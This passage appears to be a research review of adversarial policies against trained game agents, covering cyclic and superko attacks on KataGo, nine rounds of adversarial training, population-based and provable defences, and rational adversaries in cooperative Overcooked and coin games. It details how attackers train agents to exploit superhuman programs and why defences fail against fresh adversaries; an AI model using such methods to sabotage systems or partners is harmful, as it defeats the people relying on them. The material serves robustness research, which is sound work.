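Suppose agents are points on the rim of a disc of radius 1, and an agent $\theta$ degrees clockwise of its opponent scores $\sin\theta$. If each round of self-play moves the agent 30 degrees clockwise, every new agent beats the last one by 0.5. After six rounds, the agent is on the opposite side of the disc and ties with the original. After seven, it loses to the original by 0.5. After twelve, it is back where it started, even though every new agent beat the one before it.

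A player that chose at random among those twelve agents would tie with every possible opponent, which is the best anyone can guarantee in this game. *Fictitious play*, an idealised form of self-play, also mixes earlier agents. Each new agent is a best response to the average of all earlier ones, and in simple zero-sum games that average approaches an equilibrium. KataGo instead plays its current self, learns from a window of recent games, and improves in small steps without computing a full best response.

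Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play on two games in which players divide limited resources, and it did worse than methods that train against a whole population. However, they chose the games for being highly cyclic, and part of self-play's disadvantage came from entering only its final agent in the comparison. When they entered every agent self-play had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in one of the games.

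The disc game also doesn't closely model what happened to KataGo. An agent that cycled through the same strategies would start losing to earlier versions of itself, but KataGo kept getting stronger, and the opponent that beats it is one its training never produced.

Balduzzi and colleagues had already noted that an agent that seems worse than the others in a population may belong to a cycle that the population only partly reveals. If everyone else plays rock or paper, rock looks useless until someone plays scissors. The adversary would likewise look useless in a tournament of human amateurs. The theory explains why self-play can fail to find such opponents, but it doesn't predict what they will do or which weakness they will exploit.

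### Do cycles disappear as players improve?

Research published before the KataGo attack gave a reason to expect strong Go programs to be largely free of this problem. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the strategies in games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest at fairly low skill, where many styles of play counter each other. It narrows towards the best strategies, where skill decides most games, and towards the worst, where players are trying to lose.

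To measure the width, they find an equilibrium mixture over a set of agents, group the agents it uses into a first cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. Large clusters indicate many cycles. They applied this to nine games, most with about 1,000 agents. Most of the agents were search programs with different search depths and random seeds. In the real games, the clusters were largest at middle skill levels and shrank as skill increased further.

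The Go experiment, however, used a 3 × 3 board, which is much too small for a cyclic attack. Its sample also contained no agents trained to beat one particular opponent. It is therefore reasonable evidence about ordinary search programs on a tiny board, but it could not have detected an opponent like the cyclic-adversary.

Adding one such opponent can change how the players cluster. Suppose the players are KataGo, a professional and a novice, and the stronger player always wins. Each then forms a cluster of one. If we add the adversary, which beats KataGo and loses to both humans, then KataGo, the professional and the adversary form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium mixture uses each of these three a third of the time and leaves out the novice, who loses to two of them. The top cluster has grown from one player to three, and it now includes the adversary, which loses to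 the novice.

Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the claim that comparisons between highly capable Go players are mostly transitive. That is fair for opponents trained to exploit a particular program, but ratings still predict results well among players who are trying to be good at Go in general.

The spinning-top hypothesis could still be true, because it says that cycles fade near the equilibrium, and KataGo may be far from equilibrium even though it is much better than any human. Wu, quoted by Scientific American, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Even if the hypothesis is true, it is little reassurance about any actual program, because nobody can measure how far a Go program is from equilibrium.

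Czarnecki and colleagues recognized part of the problem, warning that a learning algorithm told to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that happens to beat them. They also suggest that cycles affect algorithms more than people, and they prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each player identifies itself with a code in its first stones, looks up the opponent's code in a table, and then either accepts the win or resigns. This can produce any pattern of wins and losses, but only because the players lose on purpose. KataGo doesn't, so the proof does little to explain why it loses to the adversary.

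### What scarcity and self-play leave unexplained

People rarely see large rings either. Yet Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the cyclic attack, usually by capturing the group inside the ring in time. A person who knows that each liberty counts once can apply the rule to a shape they have never seen. KataGo played tens of millions of games without learning a rule that general. Scarce data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Networks and people must also generalise differently, and none of the experiments shows how.

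The evidence that self-play causes these weaknesses is still circumstantial. All the Go programs known to have the weakness probably learned in broadly the same way, so researchers can't tell whether the cause is self-play or deep learning in general, an alternative explanation that Tseng and colleagues also mention. To find out, someone would have to train the same network to a similar strength by another method, for example against a varied population of opponents, and then attack both versions with equal effort. The league-trained Street Fighter agent suggests that varied opponents alone may not be enough to prevent such weaknesses.

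Even within Go, rings can't be the whole explanation, since a later adversary beat KataGo with a trick that involves no ring at all.

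## Does training against the adversary remove the weakness?

The obvious remedy is *adversarial training*, which means training the victim further on games or positions that an adversary has produced. This usually stops that adversary. To find out whether the weakness is gone, researchers have to freeze the retrained victim and train a *fresh adversary* against it.

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in You Shall Not Pass against an adversary that had been beating it in 87% of games. After retraining, the runner lost only about 10% of games to that adversary. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost the ability to get past a normal blocker. A second runner, trained against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random before each game, kept most of its ordinary skill. It lost 57% of games to the normal blocker, compared with 48% for the original runner.

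The team then repeated the attack against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They tripped the runner by lying flat on the ground, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it. Tripping over an obstacle is a more ordinary failure than falling without contact, so the retraining may well have removed the original flaw, but it did not make the runner any safer against an attacker who could train again.

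Testing against only the old adversary would have missed this. Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that a later team hardened its victims in the same way but never attacked the hardened versions directly.

### KataGo trains on rings

Wu defends KataGo through the self-play from ring positions mentioned earlier, which doesn't involve playing the adversary. This training began in December 2022 with 0.08% of self-play games, and the share grew as online players found other kinds of ring. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so its value network learns to predict which side wins.

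Adversarial training worked well against the original cyclic-adversary. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' website, KataGo's May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that adversary without search. The undefended network, also without search, had lost every game.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended network, and Tseng and colleagues later attacked two newer networks. The results were these:

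| KataGo network | Adversary | GPU-days of new training | Total training, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
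| May 2024 | Big | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

New training means what each adversary needed beyond the network it started from, while the total includes the training it inherited. (The original adversary's share is 10% here, not the 14% given earlier, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training.)

The continuous-adversary is so named because the team kept switching to KataGo's latest network over several months of training. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous-adversary and the gift-adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift-adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But another 293 GPU-days of training produced the big-adversary, which beat the new network three times out of four at 4,096 visits. Its win rate was still rising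 when the team stopped training it.

These figures show no sign that KataGo was becoming steadily harder to attack. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much training on rings as the May 2023 one, yet it lost more often, probably in part because the later attack was better. The big-adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, without having trained against it, while the continuous-adversary won 27%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the continuous-adversary had happened on a narrow kind of ring that left little room for improvement.

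Deep search protects the defended networks better than it protected the undefended one. The original adversary won 82% of its games even when KataGo searched a million positions per move. The retrained adversary won only 7 of 40 games against the May 2023 network searching 100,000 positions per move, although with so few games the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%.

All the adversaries in the table except the gift-adversary still win by capturing a ring. The adversary of May 2023 moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. The continuous-adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the big-adversary makes the ring large and oblong. A person would defend against all of them by capturing the group inside the ring in time. KataGo evidently learned about particular rings without learning this general defense.

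Pelrine also beat the defended program by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous-adversary's method against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, the final threat had to look like an ordinary, valuable move, or KataGo would detect the danger. The big-adversary's method was easier, and it worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Both wins were against the December 2023 network, so they don't show that a person can beat the May 2024 one.

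### A gift of two stones

To encourage a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started the gift-adversary from an early version of the cyclic-adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. The gift-adversary learned to exploit *superko*, a rule that prevents endless loops by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

Suppose KataGo has a single stone inside an enemy group that is otherwise dead. KataGo adds a second stone next to it, and the adversary captures both with one move. KataGo would normally capture the capturing stone straight away, but that would restore the board to how it was before KataGo added the second stone, so the rule forbids it. KataGo has to play somewhere else, and the adversary uses its next move to make the group safe.

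The second stone is a mistake with or without superko. Without the rule, KataGo could recapture but would have gained nothing. KataGo had also trained under the rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the offer was still harmless. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, which meant that giving up stones there would revive the adversary's whole group. KataGo gave up stones there at move 344 and did something similar on the left side at move 366. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

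The gift-adversary won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. But Wu examined some older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions as the December 2023 network. He thinks the adversary more likely failed because it is highly specialised in steering the December 2023 network into those positions than because older networks lack the weakness.

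Search is a much better defence against this attack than against the cyclic attack. The gift-adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. The attack requires KataGo to search enough for the gift to look attractive but not enough to find the loss that follows, which is always only a few moves away. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come much longer before the capture. Pelrine made the gift attack work only when KataGo used a single visit, and his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work, similarly suspected that the attack delays the collapse just long enough for the network to miss it.

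### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training may have included too few examples of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues tested this by running their own, longer arms race, starting from the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. The ninth round produced the final victim, v9, and the final adversary, a9, which no victim trained against.

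The victims played 18% of their training games against the adversary, a far larger share than in Wu's defence. The rest were self-play games meant to preserve the victims' general skill, which worked fairly well. At 4,096 visits, v9 is about 107 rating points weaker than the network it came from and loses 66% of their games, but it is still far above human level.

Each victim quickly learned to beat its current adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though rarely in all of them. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. At only four visits, however, the victims remained vulnerable even to adversaries they had trained against.

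a9 won 59% of games against v9 when v9 used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although a9 had never trained against more than 512. Its attack is again cyclic, with a small diamond-shaped group inside the ring. Attacks from earlier rounds used large inner groups, small ones near the edge, and groups with *kos*, places where the two sides can keep recapturing a single stone. The team thinks that anyone who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

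An outside attacker might not have the eight earlier victims to train against, so the team trained another adversary directly against v9, starting from the same early network as the gift-adversary. This *atari-adversary* won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The atari-adversary leaves many of its own stones in *atari*, meaning that v9 could capture them on its next move. It also gets v9 to build a ring containing *bamboo joints*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. A joint is normally safe, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can connect on the other. When the adversary finally threatens to split a joint, v9 connects it, which fills the ring's last spare liberty and lets the adversary capture the whole ring. v9 could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

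A third attack, the *stall-adversary*, started from the finished cyclic-adversary and won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. It begins by passing several times. When it plays Black, it depends on a setting that stops v9 from passing in reply, because v9 would win at once by doing so.

The adversaries usually searched 600 positions per move, slightly more than v9's 512, but that advantage doesn't explain their success. The stall-adversary did just as well when it searched only 64 positions per move, and the atari-adversary won 13% of games with no search.

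The results at 4,096 visits don't prove that v9 is nearly safe from an outsider. The original cyclic-adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari-adversary might or might not have done the same with more training.

A failed attack can make a vulnerable agent look robust. In the arms race, the adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly against their own victims, but a9 later beat all of those victims, even at high visit counts.

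### Why the attack costs 18 times as much

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims only 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

| Round | GPU-days for the victim | GPU-days for the adversary | Most visits the victim used in the adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
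| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Most of the difference in compute comes from the number of training steps. The adversaries trained for 3,587 million steps, 14 times the victims' 256 million. Each adversary step also took about 30% more compute.

The victim received a steady supply of games showing a known trap and had to learn how to escape it, while the adversary had to discover a new trap that worked against a victim that had just learned to escape the old one. The ratio therefore compares the compute needed to find a new attack with the compute needed to fix a known one. It doesn't mean that making a program safe takes one-eighteenth of the compute needed to break it. A defender who wants to find the next weakness before an attacker does also has to spend compute on searching for attacks. That search limited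 this experiment, which ended when the team had used up its computing budget.

In the fourth round, the team used about 420 GPU-days training against a half-finished victim, which later seemed unnecessary. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less compute, so that a victim can train against many more of them, and for training methods that generalise better from the attacks a victim has already seen. The second idea addresses the more basic problem, since people can understand rings without seeing hundreds of examples.

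### What the defences achieved

The repeated rounds of training did make some attacks need more compute. In each of the first two rounds, the adversary reached victims that used 1,024 visits in less than 450 GPU-days. In the fifth, it took 862 GPU-days and got no further than victims that used 32 visits. The comparison is rough, because the team changed its training settings along the way and some adversaries may just have got stuck.

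*Beyond the Board* also reports that the new attacks took more compute to find than the attack on undefended KataGo. That is true of the cyclic attacks on KataGo's own defended networks if you count the training they inherited. But the original adversary already exists, so an attacker who starts from it doesn't have to repeat that training. The gift-adversary and the atari-adversary each took less total training than the original, although both work only against fairly shallow search.

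How much the defences help therefore depends on how much the program searches. At 256 visits, the atari-adversary won over 60% of games against v9 after 500 GPU-days, reaching that level sooner than the original adversary had against the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary eventually won 97% of games against the undefended network, while the atari-adversary never won more than a few percent against v9. Defensive training seems to leave many traps that the network still misjudges but a longer search can detect in time.

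Even so, more search helps less than it should. Tseng and colleagues found that each defended program needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries as often as it beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. These adversaries are poor Go players, while the copies of the defended KataGo networks are superhuman even at 512 visits.

Training against the adversary is worthwhile for a user who expects opponents to try only published attacks, since it cut those attacks' win rates to a few percent or less. It protects much less against an attacker who has a copy of the finished program and several hundred GPU-days of compute. New adversaries have beaten every defended Go program the team tested, including the one with a transformer.

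### Practising against a whole population

After the robot experiments, Gleave and colleagues proposed training the victim against a growing pool of opponents to keep it from adapting too closely to any one of them. Czempin and Gleave tested a simple version of this in two small games. In *Laser Tag*, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. In *Simple Push*, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching the first.

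The victim trains in turn against $n$ opponents, which differ only in the random numbers that initialise their networks. The opponents then train against the victim. Every agent gets the same amount of training, so the total is $n + 1$ times the victim's alone.

As a baseline, the researchers attacked victims trained by self-play for 25 million steps. In Laser Tag, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start winning, but results varied widely and some victims resisted. In Simple Push, the attack failed until they let the players send each other any of 50 meaningless signals. That fits the earlier suggestion that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes.

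In Laser Tag, victims trained against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. Adversaries needed more training to beat these victims, and larger populations generally helped more, although the results were noisy. In Simple Push, adversaries did no better than ordinary self-play opponents, and training victims against more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

The results are encouraging, but the method takes a lot of compute. Training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much compute as training the victim alone. Even 20 opponents would have raised the compute for KataGo's 2022 network from about 21,700 GPU-days to 455,000. Opponents that differ only in their random starting points also might not discover anything as unusual as a cyclic attack. In Street Fighter II, a league that included specially trained exploiters still produced an agent that lost 94% of games to a new opponent.

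### A defence with a proof

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove that a form of adversarial training approaches the least exploitable policy. When the victim and the adversary learn at the same speed, they can cycle through strategies without settling, so the method lets the adversary learn much faster. The adversary is then close to a best response before each small change to the victim, and the victim improves against its current worst case rather than an outdated opponent.

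In the simplest version, the adversary finds an exact best response $\pi_\alpha^t$ in every round $t$, and the victim then takes one small step in the direction that most improves its expected reward $u_\nu$:

$$\pi_\nu^{t+1} = \mathcal{P}\bigl(\pi_\nu^t + \eta\,\nabla_{\pi_\nu} u_\nu(\pi_\nu^t, \pi_\alpha^t)\bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{P}$ adjusts the result so that the victim's action probabilities are valid. For any margin $\delta > 0$, the theorem guarantees that after enough rounds $T$,

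$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{ex}(\pi_\nu^t) \;\le\; \min_{\pi_\nu} \mathrm{ex}(\pi_\nu) + \delta.$$

The victim's average exploitability over the rounds is then within $\delta$ of the lowest possible. The more practical version replaces the adversary's exact best response with an ordinary learning step. The adversary's step size is proportional to $\delta^4$, and the victim's to $\delta^8$. Reducing $\delta$ from 1 to 0.1 therefore makes the adversary's steps 10,000 times smaller and the victim's 100 million times smaller.

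The proof assumes that each policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. The number of rounds it requires grows as a polynomial in the number of states, which is impractical for a game with around $10^{170}$ positions. A neural network avoids the table by generalising between positions, but the cyclic attack exploits bad generalisation.

The theorem also requires a bound on the *mismatch coefficient*, which measures how much more often play reaches a state than a game begins there. Normal games of Go always begin with an empty board, so every other position has a starting probability of zero. The coefficient is therefore infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Starting games from many positions would help, and Wu's training does this on a small scale for rings.

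Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated sumo robots and on Kuhn poker, a game small enough for them to calculate the exact best response. In both, the method produced less exploitable victims than self-play or adversarial training at a single speed. But they could measure the robots' exploitability only by training an attacker, so a better attacker might exploit them more. In the Street Fighter II experiment, the best agents trained at two speeds still lost at least 90% of games to a dedicated exploiter.

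### Methods that nobody has tried on Go

Tseng and colleagues name two other methods that might automatically find strategies like the cyclic attack and train agents to withstand them. *Policy-space response oracles* repeatedly add a new opponent trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. *DeepNash* adjusts the learning process to bring it closer to a Nash equilibrium. Its developers used it for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go is not an obvious obstacle.

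Neither method has a published test against a fresh adversary in full-sized Go. Success at Stratego doesn't prove that a program is hard to exploit, just as KataGo's success at Go didn't. Policy-space response oracles didn't protect the Street Fighter II agents from exploiters either.

Another option is to let the victim keep learning during the attack, so that it could respond before the adversary has perfected its strategy. This wouldn't help if the attacker had a private copy of the victim to practise on.

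### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's public training run began in November 2020 and is still active. Its training site has offered a larger type of network since May 2024, and two strong networks from outside contributors appeared there in March and April 2026. The April network is the strongest with a reliable rating, and the project has started using it to generate self-play games.

The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. They are good evidence that the program has become stronger at ordinary Go, but they can't show whether it has become harder to exploit.

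Nobody appears to have published an adversary trained against a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. Tseng and colleagues left out even the first of the larger networks in 2024, because attacking it would have required them to update their modified version of KataGo. The current networks may well have similar weaknesses, since newly trained adversaries beat all three defended KataGo networks that researchers attacked. It is unknown how hard those weaknesses would now be to exploit, or whether an attack would still work against deep search.

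## What counts as a weakness when the partner is supposed to cooperate?

In Go, the adversary gains whatever the victim loses, so it has to play well against the victim to hurt it. In a cooperative cooking game, the two players share a score. An adversary that wants its teammate to do badly can stand in the way or refuse to cook. The victim's score then falls to zero, but any other teammate's would too, so the attacker has learned nothing about the victim.

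Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage*, because the adversary acts against its own interest in the game. Lauffer and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which both players receive the same reward:

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
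| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Actions C and D are like two conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right, and action E makes the task fail. An adversary trained to minimise the victim's reward always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it can't learn anything from training against this adversary.

### Requiring the adversary to suit somebody

Lauffer and colleagues repair the method by restricting the adversary. It must be *rational* in a particular sense, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one policy a partner might have:

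$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \ \text{for some partner policy } \pi'.$$

Here $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. E is never a best response, since C or D earns more against any partner, but D is the best response to B. So if the victim always plays A, the rational adversary plays D and the victim earns 0. That result is informative because the victim would have earned 1 by playing B.

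If the victim plays A with probability $p$, it averages $p$ against C and $1-p$ against D, and a rational adversary can hold it to the smaller of the two. The victim's best guarantee is 0.5, which it gets by playing A half the time. But with a partner that always plays C, this mixed policy earns 0.5, while always playing A would earn 1.

No victim can do well with both kinds of partner in a single round, so a low score with a rational partner isn't always a flaw that training could remove. The low score is more likely to be such a flaw when the victim can observe what its partner is doing and has time to adjust.

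In a zero-sum game, the condition changes nothing, because a policy that minimises the victim's reward is already a best response to the victim itself. It also allows a good deal of harm where interests only partly conflict. In the game of chicken, an adversary that never yields is rational, since that is the best response to a partner who always yields. Lauffer and colleagues' restricted and unrestricted adversaries both learn to do this, and the victim has to give way. (Social dilemmas between language models, which come up in the next section, have the same mixture of shared and opposed interests.)

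### Steering the adversary through its practice partner

An attacker can't check a policy against every possible partner, so Lauffer and colleagues build the condition into the training. Their algorithm, *rational policy gradient*, adds a helper agent called the *manipulator*. The adversary is trained only to score well with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game. The manipulator is trained to steer the adversary toward behaviour that works badly with the victim.

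If the victim always plays A, the manipulator plays B in the practice game. The adversary therefore learns to play D, which earns 0 with the real victim. The manipulator cannot teach the adversary to play E, because E isn't worth playing with any practice partner.

With neural networks, the adversary has parameters $\theta$ and the manipulator has parameters $\phi$. The adversary first takes a learning step that raises its practice score $U$:

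$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta U(\theta, \phi).$$

The manipulator then changes its own parameters to lower the victim's reward against the updated adversary:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \kappa\,\nabla_\phi\, u_\nu\bigl(\pi_\nu, \pi_{\theta'}\bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are step sizes. What the adversary learns depends on whom it practises with, so $\theta'$ depends on $\phi$ and the second gradient isn't zero. Changing one's behaviour to influence what another agent learns is called *opponent shaping*. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

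An adversary trained only with the manipulator might fail with the victim just because the victim was unfamiliar. Lauffer and colleagues therefore give a small weight (10% or 15% in the experiments below) to training with the victim, in which the adversary also tries to score well. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

The method needs large batches of games because its gradient estimates are noisy, and there is no proof that the adversary it produces will be rational. The definition also has a loophole, because if one cook permanently blocks the plates, the team scores zero whatever the other cook does, and every policy, even sabotage, is technically a best response. Training should mostly avoid this, since a manipulator that makes every action worthless does not reward the adversary for learning sabotage, while practice with the victim rewards cooperation.

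### Walking round the kitchen the other way

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make, plate and deliver soup. In a small kitchen called Cramped Room, a victim trained by self-play scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself. An ordinary adversary reduced this score to zero by standing in front of the plate dispenser, and the rational adversary reduced it to 4.6.

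The project page by Lauffer and colleagues shows that the victim had learned to walk clockwise around its partner. The rational adversary walks counterclockwise, which is just as sensible. When the two meet, each acts as if the other will move out of the way, and their work stops.

The adversary also fails to step aside, so it isn't obvious that the victim is to blame. But another experiment suggests that a cook in this kitchen doesn't have to be so rigid. Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of agents to score well with their own copies but badly with each other, a method meant to produce different styles of play. Without the rationality condition, the agents scored 240 with their copies and 1.25 with each other, because they blocked the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner. With the condition, they scored 240 in both cases. This doesn't prove that they would also score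 240 with the counterclockwise adversary.

The victim's weakness is probably not very partner-specific, unlike KataGo's trouble with rings, because an ordinary partner with different habits can be enough to expose it. Lauffer and colleagues found that self-play agents often scored close to zero with agents trained by other methods. Some of those partners were saboteurs, but in a kitchen called Forced Coordination, even two groups of self-play agents were incompatible when their training differed only in how strongly it encouraged random actions. *PopGen* (2026) reports that self-play agents' scores in Overcooked fall to zero with the worst of a set of partners kept out of training.

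Self-play tends to remove obvious weaknesses in Go, but there is good reason to expect it to leave them in place in cooperative games. Exposing a partner's weakness in a cooperative game lowers the shared score, so both copies learn to avoid doing so. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still describes self-play agents as learning patterns that work only with themselves.

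The failure may also be fairly easy to fix. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on additional situations that might arise with unknown partners. It concluded that most failures with new partners in Overcooked happen because agents have seen too few situations, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination. On that view, the clockwise cook fails mainly because it has rarely had to deal with someone coming the other way. The weakness is still real, but it is poor evidence of how agents would do in tasks where partners must work out a convention together. *OvercookedV2* also introduced a new version of the game in which having seen many situations is not enough.

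### One victim, two very different results

Lauffer and colleagues compared more victims in a game where two agents move around a grid collecting green and red coins. When the agents meet and interact, the game draws one coin at random from each agent's collection. Both earn 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. For this test, neither agent could see the other's position.

The researchers attacked each frozen victim with three kinds of adversary. The first could lower the score by any means, and the second also tried to lower it but had to act rationally. The third had to act rationally too, but it aimed to maximise *regret*, which is how much more another agent could earn with this adversary than the victim does. To estimate regret, the researchers trained an extra agent to work well with the adversary.

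| How the victim trained | Score at end of training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational adversary, minimising score | Rational adversary, maximising regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With a deliberately different, rational partner | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a rational adversary maximising regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Against a rational adversary minimising score | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
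| Against an unrestricted adversary maximising regret | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The unrestricted adversary collects no coins, so every victim scores zero and the test shows no difference between them. Two other victims, trained with partners that were allowed to sabotage the game, scored zero in every column because they had never learned to play.

The self-play victim scores 0.96 against the rational adversary found by the score-minimising attack and 0.16 against the other. Both adversaries had to satisfy the same condition, so the score-minimising attack could in principle have found the second one, but it didn't. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that this attack finds weaknesses inconsistently. If they had used it alone, the two most vulnerable of the trained agents would have looked the most robust.

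Victims trained against rational adversaries score at least 0.72 in both tests, so the training seems to have helped. But these scores may be too favourable. If a victim can't see its partner and collects both colours equally, it would match a single-colour partner about half the time. To do much better with every such partner, it would have to infer the partner's colour from other clues, such as which coins are missing. If it doesn't, a better attack should be able to reduce its score further.

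All of these environments are small. The coin and kitchen agents used networks with two layers of 64 units, and no training run took more than 24 hours on one GPU. Lauffer and colleagues also tried the card game Hanabi, but with three or four colours instead of five. The results show that a rational adversary can find weaknesses in a cooperative agent, but not that an agent as strong at a cooperative task as KataGo is at Go would have similar ones.

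### Careless, faulty and hostile partners

Real partners also drop plates, misread recipes and have broken sensors. If the resulting behaviour is not a best response to any partner's policy, the rationality condition excludes it. An agent could therefore do well with every rational partner and still be unable to cope when a teammate makes a mistake.

The condition excludes hostile teammates too. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) describes an attack in which one member of a team turns against the others. At each step, a second learning agent picks the action for each teammate that would most harm the team, and the adversary learns to steer its teammates toward those actions. The team's failure may reveal a weakness if a better team could have isolated or worked around the adversary.

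We can judge such cases by regret, which *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) also uses, without requiring the partner to be rational. In the matrix game, the regret against E is $-1 - (-1) = 0$, so the victim isn't at fault. Any agent will score less when working with a clumsy cook who drops half the plates, but a victim that scores much less than another agent would with the same cook has a weakness.

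However, high regret doesn't always mean the victim could have learned to do better. Wang, Nativi and colleagues imagine a robot chef that stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. A partner that keeps its distance does well, so a victim that comes near has high regret. But once the robot has stopped, no partner can finish a dish, and the victim gets no more feedback on how to cooperate.

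They therefore want training partners to remain *competent*, meaning that some partner could still do well with them from the situations the victim actually reaches. This differs from the rationality condition because the robot chef can be the best response to a partner that keeps its distance, yet become useless after the stop. A clumsy but willing teammate may also be competent without being the best response to anyone.

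Excluding the robot chef makes sense in training, where the victim needs something to learn from, but less so in a safety test, because machines with emergency stops are common. Wang, Nativi and colleagues point out that a safety rule could produce the same behaviour, so they define sabotage by what the training rewards rather than by what the teammate does.

### Other ways to find difficult teammates

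*ROTATE* alternates between training a new teammate to maximise the agent's regret and training the agent with all the teammates produced so far. The teammate also earns reward for doing well with its own best partner, including when they start from situations it reached with the agent. In a small matrix game with a sabotage move, a simpler regret method produced teammates that were almost certain to sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while the probability of sabotage with *ROTATE* was close to zero in all of them.

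Wang, Nativi and colleagues then tested agents with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates in each of six tasks, five of them in Overcooked. *ROTATE* had the best average result in every task except an Overcooked kitchen where each cook can work alone. Agents trained with partners that simply minimised the score did best there, presumably because a saboteur can't ruin the whole task.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, train a generative model to imitate simulated agents that cooperate, then freeze it. The adversary can search only among the partners this model can produce, looking for those with whom the agent has high regret. When the adversary minimised the score instead, it chose partners such as one that stood still in a corner, so training the model on cooperative data didn't by itself guarantee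 useful partners.

The agents also played with 40 people. In one kitchen, the new method scored 38% higher than the previous best method, and in another the difference was not significant. These results are better evidence of practical value than results with simulated partners alone. But the model learned from simulated agents, and the adversary can't find a weakness that appears only with partners outside the model's range.

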